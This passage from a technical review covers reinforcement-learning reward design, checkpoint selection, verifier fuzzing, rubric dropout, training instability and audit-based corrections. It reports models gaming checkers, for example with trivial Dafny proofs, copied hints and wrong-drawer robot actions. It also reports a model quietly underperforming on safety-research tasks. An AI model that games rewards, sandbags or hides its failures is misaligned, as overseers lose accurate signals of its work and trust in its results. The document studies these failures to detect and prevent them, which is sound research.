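The notes are close to what the reward-seeking hypothesis predicts, since a habit that was rewarded in some environments spread to others where it had no purpose. They could also be a simple verbal tic, like the "Thanks for the question." that Feng and colleagues planted in their model. Unlike removing the notes, a test like the one Højmark and colleagues ran would distinguish between these explanations, because a tic should persist whatever the model learns about its grader.

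By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from hackable rewards to broken tasks. Some had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company did not notice a tendency to hack rewards until late in training.

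Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the security incidents, but it does not consider them the only cause. In a September follow-up, it reported that it could not find a single root cause, but that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing, had become less common in successive production models. It tentatively attributes this decline to improvements in its training environments. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

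Reward-seeking doesn't readily explain every unwanted change during reinforcement learning. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find its exact cause.

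## Is an intermediate checkpoint better than the final one?

Returning to an earlier checkpoint removed some undesirable behaviours from Claude Mythos Preview but discarded three days of training. Usually the question is whether an earlier checkpoint is more accurate than the final one, which requires scores from many points in the run. In all of the runs below, the score on held-out tasks peaked before training ended. Some of the later declines are no larger than chance would produce, and the rest have different causes.

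### Runs measured at many steps

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each program comes with a formal specification and software tries to prove that the code meets it. An answer earned a reward of 1 for a complete proof, 0.1 for code that compiled without a proof, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on 265 validation problems rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430, close to the training reward of 0.595. By the last step, 500, the training reward had risen to 0.752, but the validation reward had fallen to 0.539. When Tan later repeated the experiment on tasks with better specifications, the validation reward fell much more steeply.

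In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines from an ordinary user account. An attempt succeeds if the model reads a secret from a file that only the administrator can open. The researchers compared four rewards: success alone, success with a bonus for using fewer rounds of commands, success with a bonus for taking less time, and success with both bonuses. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 100 attempts on new machines, which had the same ten kinds of weakness as the training machines but different passwords, file names and exploitable programs. Success on the training machines stayed high until the end.

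A third case, concerning format, comes from *R²PO*, in which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on school word problems with ordinary GRPO as a baseline for their own method. The training reward required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between tags. The evaluation script also required each kind of tag to appear only once. Late in the run, the model began to open a new reasoning block for every step of a solution. Format errors rose from 0.125% of answers at step 100 to 2.75% at step 2,000, 6.875% at 2,500 and 46.625% at 3,000. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 800 answers, which would mean that errors rose from 1 to 373. In the paper's examples, the model's arithmetic is still correct.

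Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a reward that isn't strictly verifiable. Each prompt came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "well-organized", and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answer to meet. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on outside benchmarks and had both the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

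The table gives scores on held-out tasks. The rubric scores are the stronger judge's.

| Task | Reward | Peak step | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny programs | Proof, with partial credit | 430 | 0.581 | 0.539 (step 500) |
| Dafny, better specifications | Proof, with partial credit | 120 | 0.247 | 0.097 (step 150) |
| Linux machines | Success only | 200 | 88% | 83% (step 1,000) |
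| Linux machines | Success, fewer rounds | 400 | 90% | 75% (step 1,000) |
| Linux machines | Success, less time | 300 | 90% | 87% (step 1,000) |
| Linux machines | Success, both bonuses | 200 | 87% | 79% (step 1,000) |
| Word problems, answers in valid format | Correct answer, tags present | 100 | 99.9% | 53.4% (step 3,000) |
| Medical questions | Rubric | about 240 | 31.2% | 28.2% (mean of steps 400–600) |
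| Science questions | Rubric | about 200 | 67.5% | about 46% (step 600) |

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

A test score is partly luck, and the highest of many scores is probably a lucky one. Suppose that a model stops improving at a true success rate of 80%, and a team tests ten checkpoints from then on, each on 100 new tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best checkpoint would score about 86% on average and the last one about 80%. A plot of the scores would show a peak followed by a fall of about six points, even though the true success rate had not changed. If the team retested the best checkpoint on new tasks, it would score 80% on average.

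| Checkpoints compared | Average excess of the best score, 100 tasks each | Average excess, 1,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points | 3.2 points |

Teams usually test every checkpoint on the same tasks. An easy set of tasks then raises all the scores together, so the differences between checkpoints are less noisy and the bias is smaller than in the table. Some bias remains because the model samples its answers at random.

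If the security agent's true success rate had stayed at about 83% throughout, the best of ten checkpoints would have scored about 89% by chance and the last one 83%, a fall of about six points. The average fall across the four rewards was 7.75 points, only a little more. The fall from 90% to 75% with the bonus for fewer rounds is too large to explain this way, but the fall from 90% to 87% with the bonus for less time is no evidence of decline. Normann and colleagues interpret all four curves as overfitting, but the evidence for three of them is weak.

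The fall from the peak score in the first Dafny run could also be noise. Each score is based on one answer to each of 265 problems, so its standard error is about three points. Tan tested the model every five steps, so the peak is the best of about 100 scores. If the true score had been level over the last 20 tests, the best of those 20 scores would have exceeded it by up to 5.7 points on average. The observed fall was 4.2 points. The gap between training and validation is better evidence of overfitting, but the final training reward of 0.752 may also be imprecise because each batch contained only 16 problems.

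The other large falls are real. Chance can't explain a drop from 0.247 to 0.097 on 230 tasks, a rise in format errors from 1 to 373, or a fall of more than 21 points in the science score. The three-point medical fall is less certain, because it is measured from the best of about 30 scores to the average of eleven later ones.

### Finding the cause of a late fall

Each of the four causes of late decline tends to leave a different pattern when a team tests saved checkpoints in several ways.

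| Cause | Training reward | New tasks, same checker | New tasks, stricter checker | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker error | Rises | Rises | Stalls or falls | Wrong answers among the accepted ones |
| Overfitting | Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls | Larger losses on less familiar tasks |
| Narrowing | Rises or stays level | Pass@1 holds, pass@k falls at large k | Pass@1 holds, pass@k falls at large k | Low entropy, repeated templates |
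| Instability | Often falls | Falls | Falls | Erratic gradients or token probabilities |

A team can look for checker error by regrading saved answers from several checkpoints with a stricter test. The training record doesn't distinguish wrong answers that the checker accepted from correct ones. Judged by that record alone, the first Dafny run looks like a success until step 430. But Tan read the model's answers to five validation problems and found that many proofs were trivial. The specification for one task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0 and passed. Another specification, about the area of a farm, included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

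The proof checker was right every time, because the code did meet its specification. If a specification is too weak, even formally verified code can be wrong. The validation problems had the same kinds of flaw as the training problems, so exploiting those flaws raised both the training and validation curves. The peak of 0.581 therefore overstates how well the model could program, though five problems are too few to show by how much.

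For the second run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every task in a larger collection and kept 1,149 whose specifications were reasonably faithful and did not give away too much. The validation score fell along with the training reward, which dropped from 0.197 to 0.090 between steps 120 and 150. Overfitting or exploiting the checker would have raised the training reward, so the drop fits instability better, although Tan did not test for this.

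The results for the security agent trained with the bonus for fewer rounds are consistent with overfitting. Success required reading a secret file, which is difficult to fake, and the agent kept succeeding on the training machines while it got worse on new ones. Normann and colleagues noticed that agents with this bonus often tried familiar exploits in their first round, before looking for any sign that these would work. This saves time on machines like those in training but wastes it on others.

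The extra reasoning tags in *R²PO* resemble a checker error, because the training check was looser than the evaluation. But repeating the tags did not increase the reward. The repetition may have spread because it happened to accompany correct answers, or it may have drifted like the admissions of failure that Feng and colleagues studied. In either case, the remedy is a training check that penalises repeated tags.

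A model can also get worse in ways its accuracy curve doesn't show. In the vision-language models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the reasoning contradicted the answer increasingly often while accuracy rose.

### Dropping rubric items at random

In the rubric experiments, the judge was too lenient and the model's outputs also became less varied. Late in training, answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but contained little substance. On the science task, every late answer reached the length limit. A judge that was too generous by a fixed amount would not produce this divergence in scores, because it would raise every score equally. However, the stronger judge is also a language model, so its mistakes could have changed as the answers changed.

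Yang and colleagues tried to make such shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, their method removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores on different scales. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

The intuition comes from a short calculation. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the amounts that each criterion contributes to an answer's lead over its group. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the lead has

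mean (1 − f) Σaₖ and variance f(1 − f) Σaₖ².

With f = 0.5 and a total lead of 4, if one criterion supplies the whole lead, the result is either 4 or 0, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If four criteria supply 1 each, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is only 1. An answer that is better in several ways therefore gets a steadier signal than one that exploits a single criterion. The calculation ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the researchers offer it as motivation rather than an established explanation.

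The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, in per cent.

| Model and task | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

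Dropout barely changed the reward on the training tasks or the peak medical score. It mainly slowed the later decline. On the science task, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

Most of these figures come from a single run, so they may not be reliable. In the only repeated setting, where the 4-billion-parameter medical model was trained with half the criteria dropped, the second run scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which erased the three-point gain. The improvements of six or seven points on the larger model's science task are more convincing. Every run still declined after its peak, so stopping early would have helped more than dropout did.

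A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability one half removes the requirement one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes it half the time. The reported gains over ordinary dropout are 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the repeated medical setting, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

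### When the training calculation goes wrong

Training instability can ruin a run even if the checker is perfect. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced one form of instability in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

Most teams sample answers with one piece of software, built for speed, and compute updates with another. The two use the same weights but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may even choose different experts. For each token, the ratio

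ρ = (probability in the training software) / (probability in the sampling software)

should be exactly 1. Dong and colleagues use the standard deviation of ρ across all tokens in a step as their measure of mismatch. The puzzle was why the mismatch grows during training, when the software stays the same.

Their answer is that the mismatch changes what the model is learning to do. Write X for a token's contribution to the intended objective. Because the tokens come from the sampling software, the actual objective is approximately the intended one plus

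ΣCov(X, 1/ρ),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Suppose that the training software gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the sampling software gives it 0.12. Then 1/ρ is 1.2, and the token turns up 20% more often than the calculation assumes. If this happens equally in good and bad answers, the errors cancel out. If it happens more in good answers, the extra term is positive, and training can increase it by strengthening a connection that has nothing to do with solving the problem. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. The name suggests reward hacking, but no wrong answer needs to pass the checker.

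The best evidence comes from an experiment with GSPO, a stable method that limits updates for whole answers rather than single tokens. With unmodified GSPO, the mismatch did not grow abnormally in these tests. Giving every token with a probability below 0.1 just 1.2 times its usual weight made the mismatch grow, and factors of 2 and 3 made it grow faster. As it grew, the model's performance declined permanently. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made the mismatch grow, but random weights that averaged 1 did not. The problem therefore comes from a consistent bias in the weights rather than from noise alone.

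Clipping is a common safeguard that ignores tokens whose probability has already changed a lot. Unexpectedly, the mismatch between the two programs grew faster with stricter clipping of individual tokens, presumably because clipping also changes which tokens count. Reweighting tokens to correct for this mismatch slowed its growth but did not stop it, and improved validation scores.

Over the same number of steps, the mismatch rose by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model but by only 2% in a dense model with 7 billion parameters, which uses all its weights for every token. The two runs also differed in model family and training data, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

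A team can watch for this failure by plotting the mismatch alongside entropy, gradient size and the validation score. Catching it early matters because Dong and colleagues report that restarting from earlier checkpoints or changing the training batches did not prevent collapse. An earlier checkpoint may still be the best model to release, but training it further in the same way leads to the same failure. Anthropic changed its training environments before resuming from the earlier checkpoint, and a team with unstable updates would have to change the update.

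### Choosing a checkpoint

The best checkpoint depends on how the model will be used. In Chen and colleagues' overtraining experiment, longer training raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@256. A team that shows users one answer would therefore keep the later checkpoint, while a team that samples hundreds of answers and checks them would keep the earlier one. Teams should decide which measure matters before looking at the curves.

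The tasks used to choose a checkpoint should be new to the model, and the scoring should be stricter than the training reward wherever possible. For code, that means running more tests than the reward used, and for a rubric, it means using a stronger judge. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, too much to use on every training answer, but a stronger judge can be affordable if it marks only occasional checkpoints. The checks should include everything the final use depends on. In the *R²PO* baseline, running the real evaluation script at step 2,000 would have shown 22 times as many format errors as at step 100, before they became common.

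Training with several seeds shows whether the peak's position is typical of the training method or due to chance in one run. If three seeds peak at steps 280, 310 and 330, a team has some reason to stop the next run at about step 300. If they peak at steps 100, 450 and 900, the team should test each run separately. This check is most important for behaviour that the reward ignores, because it can vary widely from run to run, as the admissions of failure did.

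Testing in stages limits the bias from picking the highest-scoring checkpoint. A team could test ten checkpoints on 200 tasks, keep the best three, and test those again on 1,000 new tasks. If all three had a true score of 80%, the highest score in the second test would be about 1.1 points too high on average. Averaging each score with those of neighbouring checkpoints also helps, because real improvement is more likely than luck to last for more than one test. Whatever the procedure, the published score should come from a test set that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint. Normann and colleagues, for example, chose the reward and the checkpoint using generated machines, then tested the chosen model on a separate benchmark of 12 scenarios.

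A gain measured on the benchmark used for selection can shrink considerably on a second test set. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, searched for the five models whose pooled answers solved the most programming problems. With 250 attempts per problem, the best pool beat the best single model by 3.3% on the benchmark used to select it. On a newer version of the benchmark, pools selected on the original helped only when the number of attempts and the number of allowed submissions were both large, and they did worse than pools selected on the newer version. So part of the benefit was specific to the problems used to select the pools.

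### Weights that move in nearly straight lines

Choosing among saved checkpoints assumes that the best model is one of them. A team could also build new models by averaging the weights of two checkpoints or by extending the line between them. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain when this works. For more than 70% of a model's weights, a straight line fitted to the weight's value over the training steps explained more than 70% of its variation (R² > 0.7). The log-probabilities of individual tokens also changed almost linearly. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and several training algorithms. In supervised training of the same starting model, R² was typically about 0.4.

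Anything that accumulates small changes looks somewhat linear, so these figures should be compared with a baseline. A random walk, which has no preferred direction, gives an average R² of about 0.44. Against that baseline, the weights clearly move in a steady direction during RLVR but show little sign of doing so during supervised training.

The researchers attribute the straight path to noise. A reward of 1 or 0 for a whole answer gives little information about any single token, so most of the detail in one update is cancelled by the next, and only the directions that successful answers share accumulate. Adding noise to supervised training supports this explanation: it raised the median R² from 0.426 to 0.582, though too much noise lowered it again. Neither a smaller learning rate nor a different optimiser explained the effect.

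A straight path in the weights does not mean that the score keeps rising, just as walking in a straight line can take someone over a hill and down the other side. Extrapolation shows this directly. From the weights W at two steps a and b, the predicted weights at a later step are

W_a + β(W_b − W_a), with β greater than 1.

With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, setting β to 3 predicts the model at step 900. The predicted models' scores on AIME 2024 rose until β was about 3, then fell. The researchers attribute the drop to errors in the estimated direction, which β multiplies. The true path may also curve, or the best model may lie partway along the line.

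To limit the errors, they alternated real training with extrapolation. With cycles of 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps. Ordinary training took 1,100, hence their claim of a 6.1-fold speed-up. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps on a gentler schedule, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. After 1,200 real steps, the average over four benchmarks was 46.8% with extrapolation and 45.9% without, so the method mostly saves time early in training.

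Another version extrapolates the outputs instead of the weights. It runs two checkpoints side by side and extends the difference between their token scores. This raised the average over the same four benchmarks from 44.8% to 46.7%. The researchers say it avoids late collapse, but it requires running two models for every answer.

Averaging two checkpoints from the same run should achieve less. If the path were straight, the average of steps 100 and 300 would be the model at step 200, which the team could have saved anyway. Averaging could still cancel some of the noise around the line.

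### Combining models from separate runs

Zheng and colleagues studied a different case, in which the two models came from separate runs. Both runs started from the same model with 32 billion parameters. One rewarded programs for passing tests with short inputs, and the other used a stricter set that included long inputs, which slow programs fail by running out of time. The combined weights are

(1 − α) × loose model + α × strict model.

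Values of α between 0 and 1 average the two models, and values outside that range extrapolate. The share of hard programming problems solved hardly changed for any α from −0.5 to 1.5, but as α rose, fewer programs ran out of time or memory and more gave wrong answers or crashed. Models trained on intermediate sets of tests showed the same trade-off, so a team could get much the same range of behaviour from two runs as from a whole series. At more extreme values of α, the solve rate dropped, mostly because the models used up their token limit without producing a valid answer.

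Extrapolating beyond the strict model, to α = 2, made correct programs 1.14 times as fast on average over 141 problems that both models solved. Zheng and colleagues present this as a way to suppress reward hacking after training, by deliberately training one model that hacks and then moving the strict model's weights in the opposite direction. The method suppressed slow programs but produced more incorrect ones.

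The solve rate stayed constant across the range of α, but the set of problems solved changed a lot. The models always solved 24.4% of the hard problems and never solved 28.5%. They solved the remaining 47.2% only for some values of α, so two models with the same score may fail on quite different problems, and pooling answers from several models can help.

### Which supervised checkpoint to start from

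Developers usually train a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, so they also have to choose which checkpoint from that stage to start from. Aphale and Liu found in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that the highest-scoring checkpoint, the obvious choice, can be the worst starting point. They gave two coding models between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the examples, then trained each version with GRPO, using three seeds.

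For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the peak pass@10 after GRPO fell steadily from 0.806 to 0.481 as the supervised training got longer. This peak correlated negatively with pass@1 before reinforcement learning (−0.75) and positively with entropy (0.69). Longer supervised training had apparently made the model's answers so uniform that GRPO had few differences to learn from. Neither a KL penalty nor label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence, removed the effect.

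Aphale and Liu propose a threshold for the success rate before reinforcement learning. For groups of eight it is 8.3%, the rate at which half of all groups contain no success. They say the gradient vanishes below the threshold, which is too strong, since at a success rate of 4% about 28% of groups would still contain a success. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's success rate was always at least 4.2 times the threshold, and the model improved from every starting point, so the reversal does not happen with every model. Measuring entropy before reinforcement learning takes little compute, and for the Qwen model it would have been a better guide than the score for choosing the starting checkpoint.

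## How should rewards and training be designed for strong optimisation?

Picking a good checkpoint helps only the current run, and another run with the same reward and settings will probably decline in the same way. A team can look for faults in the reward before training, which takes little effort. Making training less likely to exploit those faults is harder. Much of the evidence on how to do so comes from learned reward models, and some of the methods tested on them cannot work when the reward is a program that returns 1 or 0.

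### Attacking the verifier first

Software engineers find bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers. For tasks with known answers, the method generates particular kinds of wrong answers, such as a solution that mentions the right number but concludes with a different one. A loose verifier and a stricter one mark every answer, and an engineer inspects those that only the loose one accepts.

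Ray built three loose verifiers with common programming mistakes. The mathematics verifier took the first number anywhere in the answer. The verifier for tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program, checked only that the required fields were present. The code verifier ran a few visible tests and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. Ray then added stricter checks one at a time.

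| Verifier | Wrong answers tried | Accepted at first | Accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 100 | final-answer marker 28, no contradictions 28, tight tolerance 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 437 | tool name 374, values 187, no extra fields 124, no duplicates 62, exact format 0 |
| Code | 100 | 55 | returned values only 26, hidden tests 0, function name 0, time limit 0 |

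Three of the checks removed nothing. They may still be worth having, because earlier checks could already have removed answers that these three would have caught if they had run first.

Ray also tried existing open-source checkers. One called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the whole set, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray treats this as a trade-off, but the stricter checker still accepted all 40 correct answers, so its strictness had no downside on this set. A third checker, for tool calls, accepted no wrong answers only because it could not read any of the 80 answers it received. A low rate of accepting wrong answers is therefore informative only alongside a count of the correct answers a checker accepts.

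The experiments run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, so the method needs very little compute. Its main weakness is that it finds only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to generate. To catch the fault in Huang's judge, a tester would have had to think of submitting a lone "{". Ray also planted the bugs that the fuzzer then found, and trained no language model. A simple search over answer templates reached a reward of 0.967 with only 15.4% of answers correct, but about half of the mathematics test cases were already exploits, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly a real model would find one.

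### Which faults to fix first

The number of faults a team finds by fuzzing and then removes can be a misleading measure of progress. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, two repairs of equal size left true accuracy up to 38 points apart. The reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a team would have had no reason to suspect the worse one from the training curve. In another experiment, they varied the checker's error rate and the number of prompts that shared a wrong answer, each over an eightfold range. The amount of sharing explained 43% of the variation in how the odds of an accepted error changed during training, and the error rate explained 12%.

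A count treats all errors alike, but training reinforces an error only when the model makes it. Li and colleagues therefore propose a different measure. Take all the occasions on which the model gives a particular wrong answer, and find the share that fall on prompts where the checker accepts it. (The full version also weights each prompt by how strongly its updates affect the others.)

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts the answer 47 on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and the model gives 47 in 30% of its attempts on those prompts and 1% of its attempts elsewhere. One attempt at every prompt then produces about 30 accepted 47s and 9 rejected ones. The effective share, meaning the fraction of 47s that are accepted, is therefore 77%, although only 10% of prompts have the fault. If the model's overall pass rate is 60%, training tends to make the error more common because the effective share is higher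 than the pass rate. If the model gave 47 equally often on all prompts, the effective share would be 10% and training would tend to make the error less common. Other influences are about as large, so comparing the effective share with the pass rate is only a rough guide.

How often the model makes an error also matters by itself. At the lower of two learning rates, the gap between the repairs was 8 points. Sharing accounted for only about 2 of those points, and the interval for that estimate includes zero. The rest arose because the model gave the two kinds of wrong answer at different rates before training.

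A team can estimate both quantities by sampling answers from the untrained model, regrading the accepted ones with a stricter test and sorting the errors by type. Zhang's trial supports starting with the untrained model, because the wrong answers accepted from it predicted where accepted errors would occur during training.

### Comparing known failures with the average

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops a related check for robots. In one task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward comes from Robometer, a neural network that estimates the probability of success from camera images, so the evidence is about a learned reward.

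Robometer passes the usual test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But it scores a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, close to chance. The overall figure is high because the robot achieves very little in most failures, and Robometer scores those low.

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. It also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

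The formula for the ideal optimum, which multiplies each attempt's probability by exp(reward/β), explains why both rose. When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, the logarithm of an outcome's frequency changes in proportion to

(mean reward of that outcome) − (mean reward of all attempts).

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. Because successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above the average, training produced more of each and fewer other failures. This happened even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes.

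The check has four steps:

1. Collect attempts from the policy before training.
2. Label each one as a success, a known kind of failure or another failure.
3. Score them all with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if a known kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace.

The last step takes some judgement. In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes, and it mostly chose between them by position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues therefore compared those two outcomes instead of using the average of all attempts. They predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. After training, the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and seven of them were made before training. The check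 took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

The check needs a small change when the reward is 1 or 0. An accepted error scores 1, which is above the average unless every answer passes, so the check would reject every imperfect verifier. It is more informative when applied to kinds of failure that pass only some of the time, where the mean reward is the acceptance rate. If programs that special-case the test inputs pass 80% of the time, and the model's answers to the same problem pass 50% of the time overall, weak optimisation should make such programs more common. This is close to Li and colleagues' comparison between the effective share and the pass rate. Neither method can assess a failure that the starting model never produces.

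Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and had Robometer score new images. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have done nothing. The average score for those failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer failures about the same as before training. The result held on a physical robot. The wrong drawer was open at the end of 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on the original reward, and 10.8% after training on the repaired one.

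A cruder repair, which gave no reward if any other drawer moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Optimising more gently did not solve the problem either. Wrong-drawer failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so a gentler run would only have delayed them. The nearest equivalent in RLVR is Helff and colleagues' renaming check, which also removes the detail that a shortcut depends on.

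### Buying correct labels during training

Tests run before training cannot cover answers that the model has not yet produced. Moya and colleagues therefore add information from audits during training to catch wrong answers that were accepted as correct. An audit reliably checks one accepted answer, perhaps using a person or a test suite that is too slow to run on every answer.

How training uses the audits matters a great deal. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, which was right about 30% of the time. Training on a learned proxy reward alone raised the proxy score to 0.959, while true accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8% to 31.8% as the model learned to copy the suggestion. Replacing the proxy's score with a verified label for 5% of answers raised final accuracy only to 32.0%, and doing so for 20%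 raised it to 44.8%.

Simple arithmetic explains this. If the proxy gives a wrong answer 1, and audits replace that score with 0 in 5% of cases, the wrong answer still earns 0.95 on average. The standard remedy is to make each audit stand for all the answers that nobody checked. With an audit rate of ρ, an audited answer receives

proxy score + (true score − proxy score) / ρ.

At an audit rate of 5%, the wrong answer gets 1 when nobody audits it and 1 − 20 = −19 when somebody does. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the true score. This adds noise, because a single audit can dominate an update. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* reports that sparse verification prevents hacking when training includes a correction.

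### Deriving projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues apply the audits to the update instead of the reward. Let **a** be the gradient of the acceptance rate, the direction to move the weights to get more answers accepted. Let **e** be the gradient of the probability that an answer is wrong but accepted, which the audits let us estimate. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the probability of a correct answer is the acceptance rate minus the probability of a wrong but accepted one, so its gradient is **a** − **e**.

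Adding −λ**e** to the ordinary update **a**, where λ sets the strength of the correction, reduces errors. But the same weights also produce correct answers, and if **e** and **a** point in similar directions, the correction cancels much of the intended effect of training.

The solution is to remove the part of **e** that lies along **a**:

**e**⊥ = **e** − (**e**·**a** / ‖**a**‖²) **a**.

What remains is at right angles to **a**, so moving along it does not change acceptance, at least for a very small step. The new update is **a** − λ**e**⊥. Multiplying it by each gradient gives the rates of change:

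- acceptance: ‖**a**‖², the same as without the correction
- accepted errors: **e**·**a** − λ‖**e**⊥‖²
- correct answers: ‖**a**‖² − **e**·**a** + λ‖**e**⊥‖²

The correction adds to correct answers the same amount that it takes from accepted errors. Errors fall if λ is large enough to make the second line negative.

A model with two weights shows the difference. Let **a** = (3, 0) and **e** = (2, 1), so that **e**⊥ = (0, 1).

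| Update | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +9 | +6 | +3 |
| Unprojected, λ = 4 | −15 | −14 | −1 |
| Projected, λ = 4 | +9 | +2 | +7 |
| Projected, λ = 8 | +9 | −2 | +11 |

The unprojected correction removes many errors but also loses correct answers. In the researchers' contextual bandit, an unprojected correction also lowered both errors and correctness at first, while the projected version lowered errors and raised correctness.

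The projected correction was also tested on the language model that had learned to copy hints. Ordinary GRPO had reduced its correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the projected correction, correctness rose to 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were. The second figure is more informative, because a team that can audit every accepted answer could use the audits as the reward.

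The method's guarantee assumes that audits cover every accepted error the policy might produce, throughout training. Auditing only some of these errors can be enough if the resulting correction points in roughly the right direction. Random selection helps because dividing each audited error's contribution by its probability of selection gives the right direction on average. The guarantee does not cover any kind of accepted answer that has no chance of being selected. Audits also give no protection against errors that both they and the verifier miss.

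The guarantee also requires the correction to stay strong enough. If D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors and κ a lower limit on the correction's effectiveness, the accepted-error share q satisfies

q(t) ≤ q(0)e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

The initial share decays, but continued pressure can keep up to D/4λκ in place. Increasing λ lowers this limit in theory, but in practice the audits give a noisy estimate of **e**, and a large λ amplifies the noise.

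So far, the evidence comes from bandit problems and one digit-replacement task with a half-billion-parameter model, where a program can audit an answer instantly. The lowest audit rate tested was 25%. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled about 5.3 million answers. If half of them passed, auditing 25% of those would mean checking about 670,000 answers, which a slow test suite could do but people could not.

### KL penalties and heavy tails

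Methods that need no new labels cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors, but they can help in practice if answers that exploit a reward tend to have some feature that correct answers lack.

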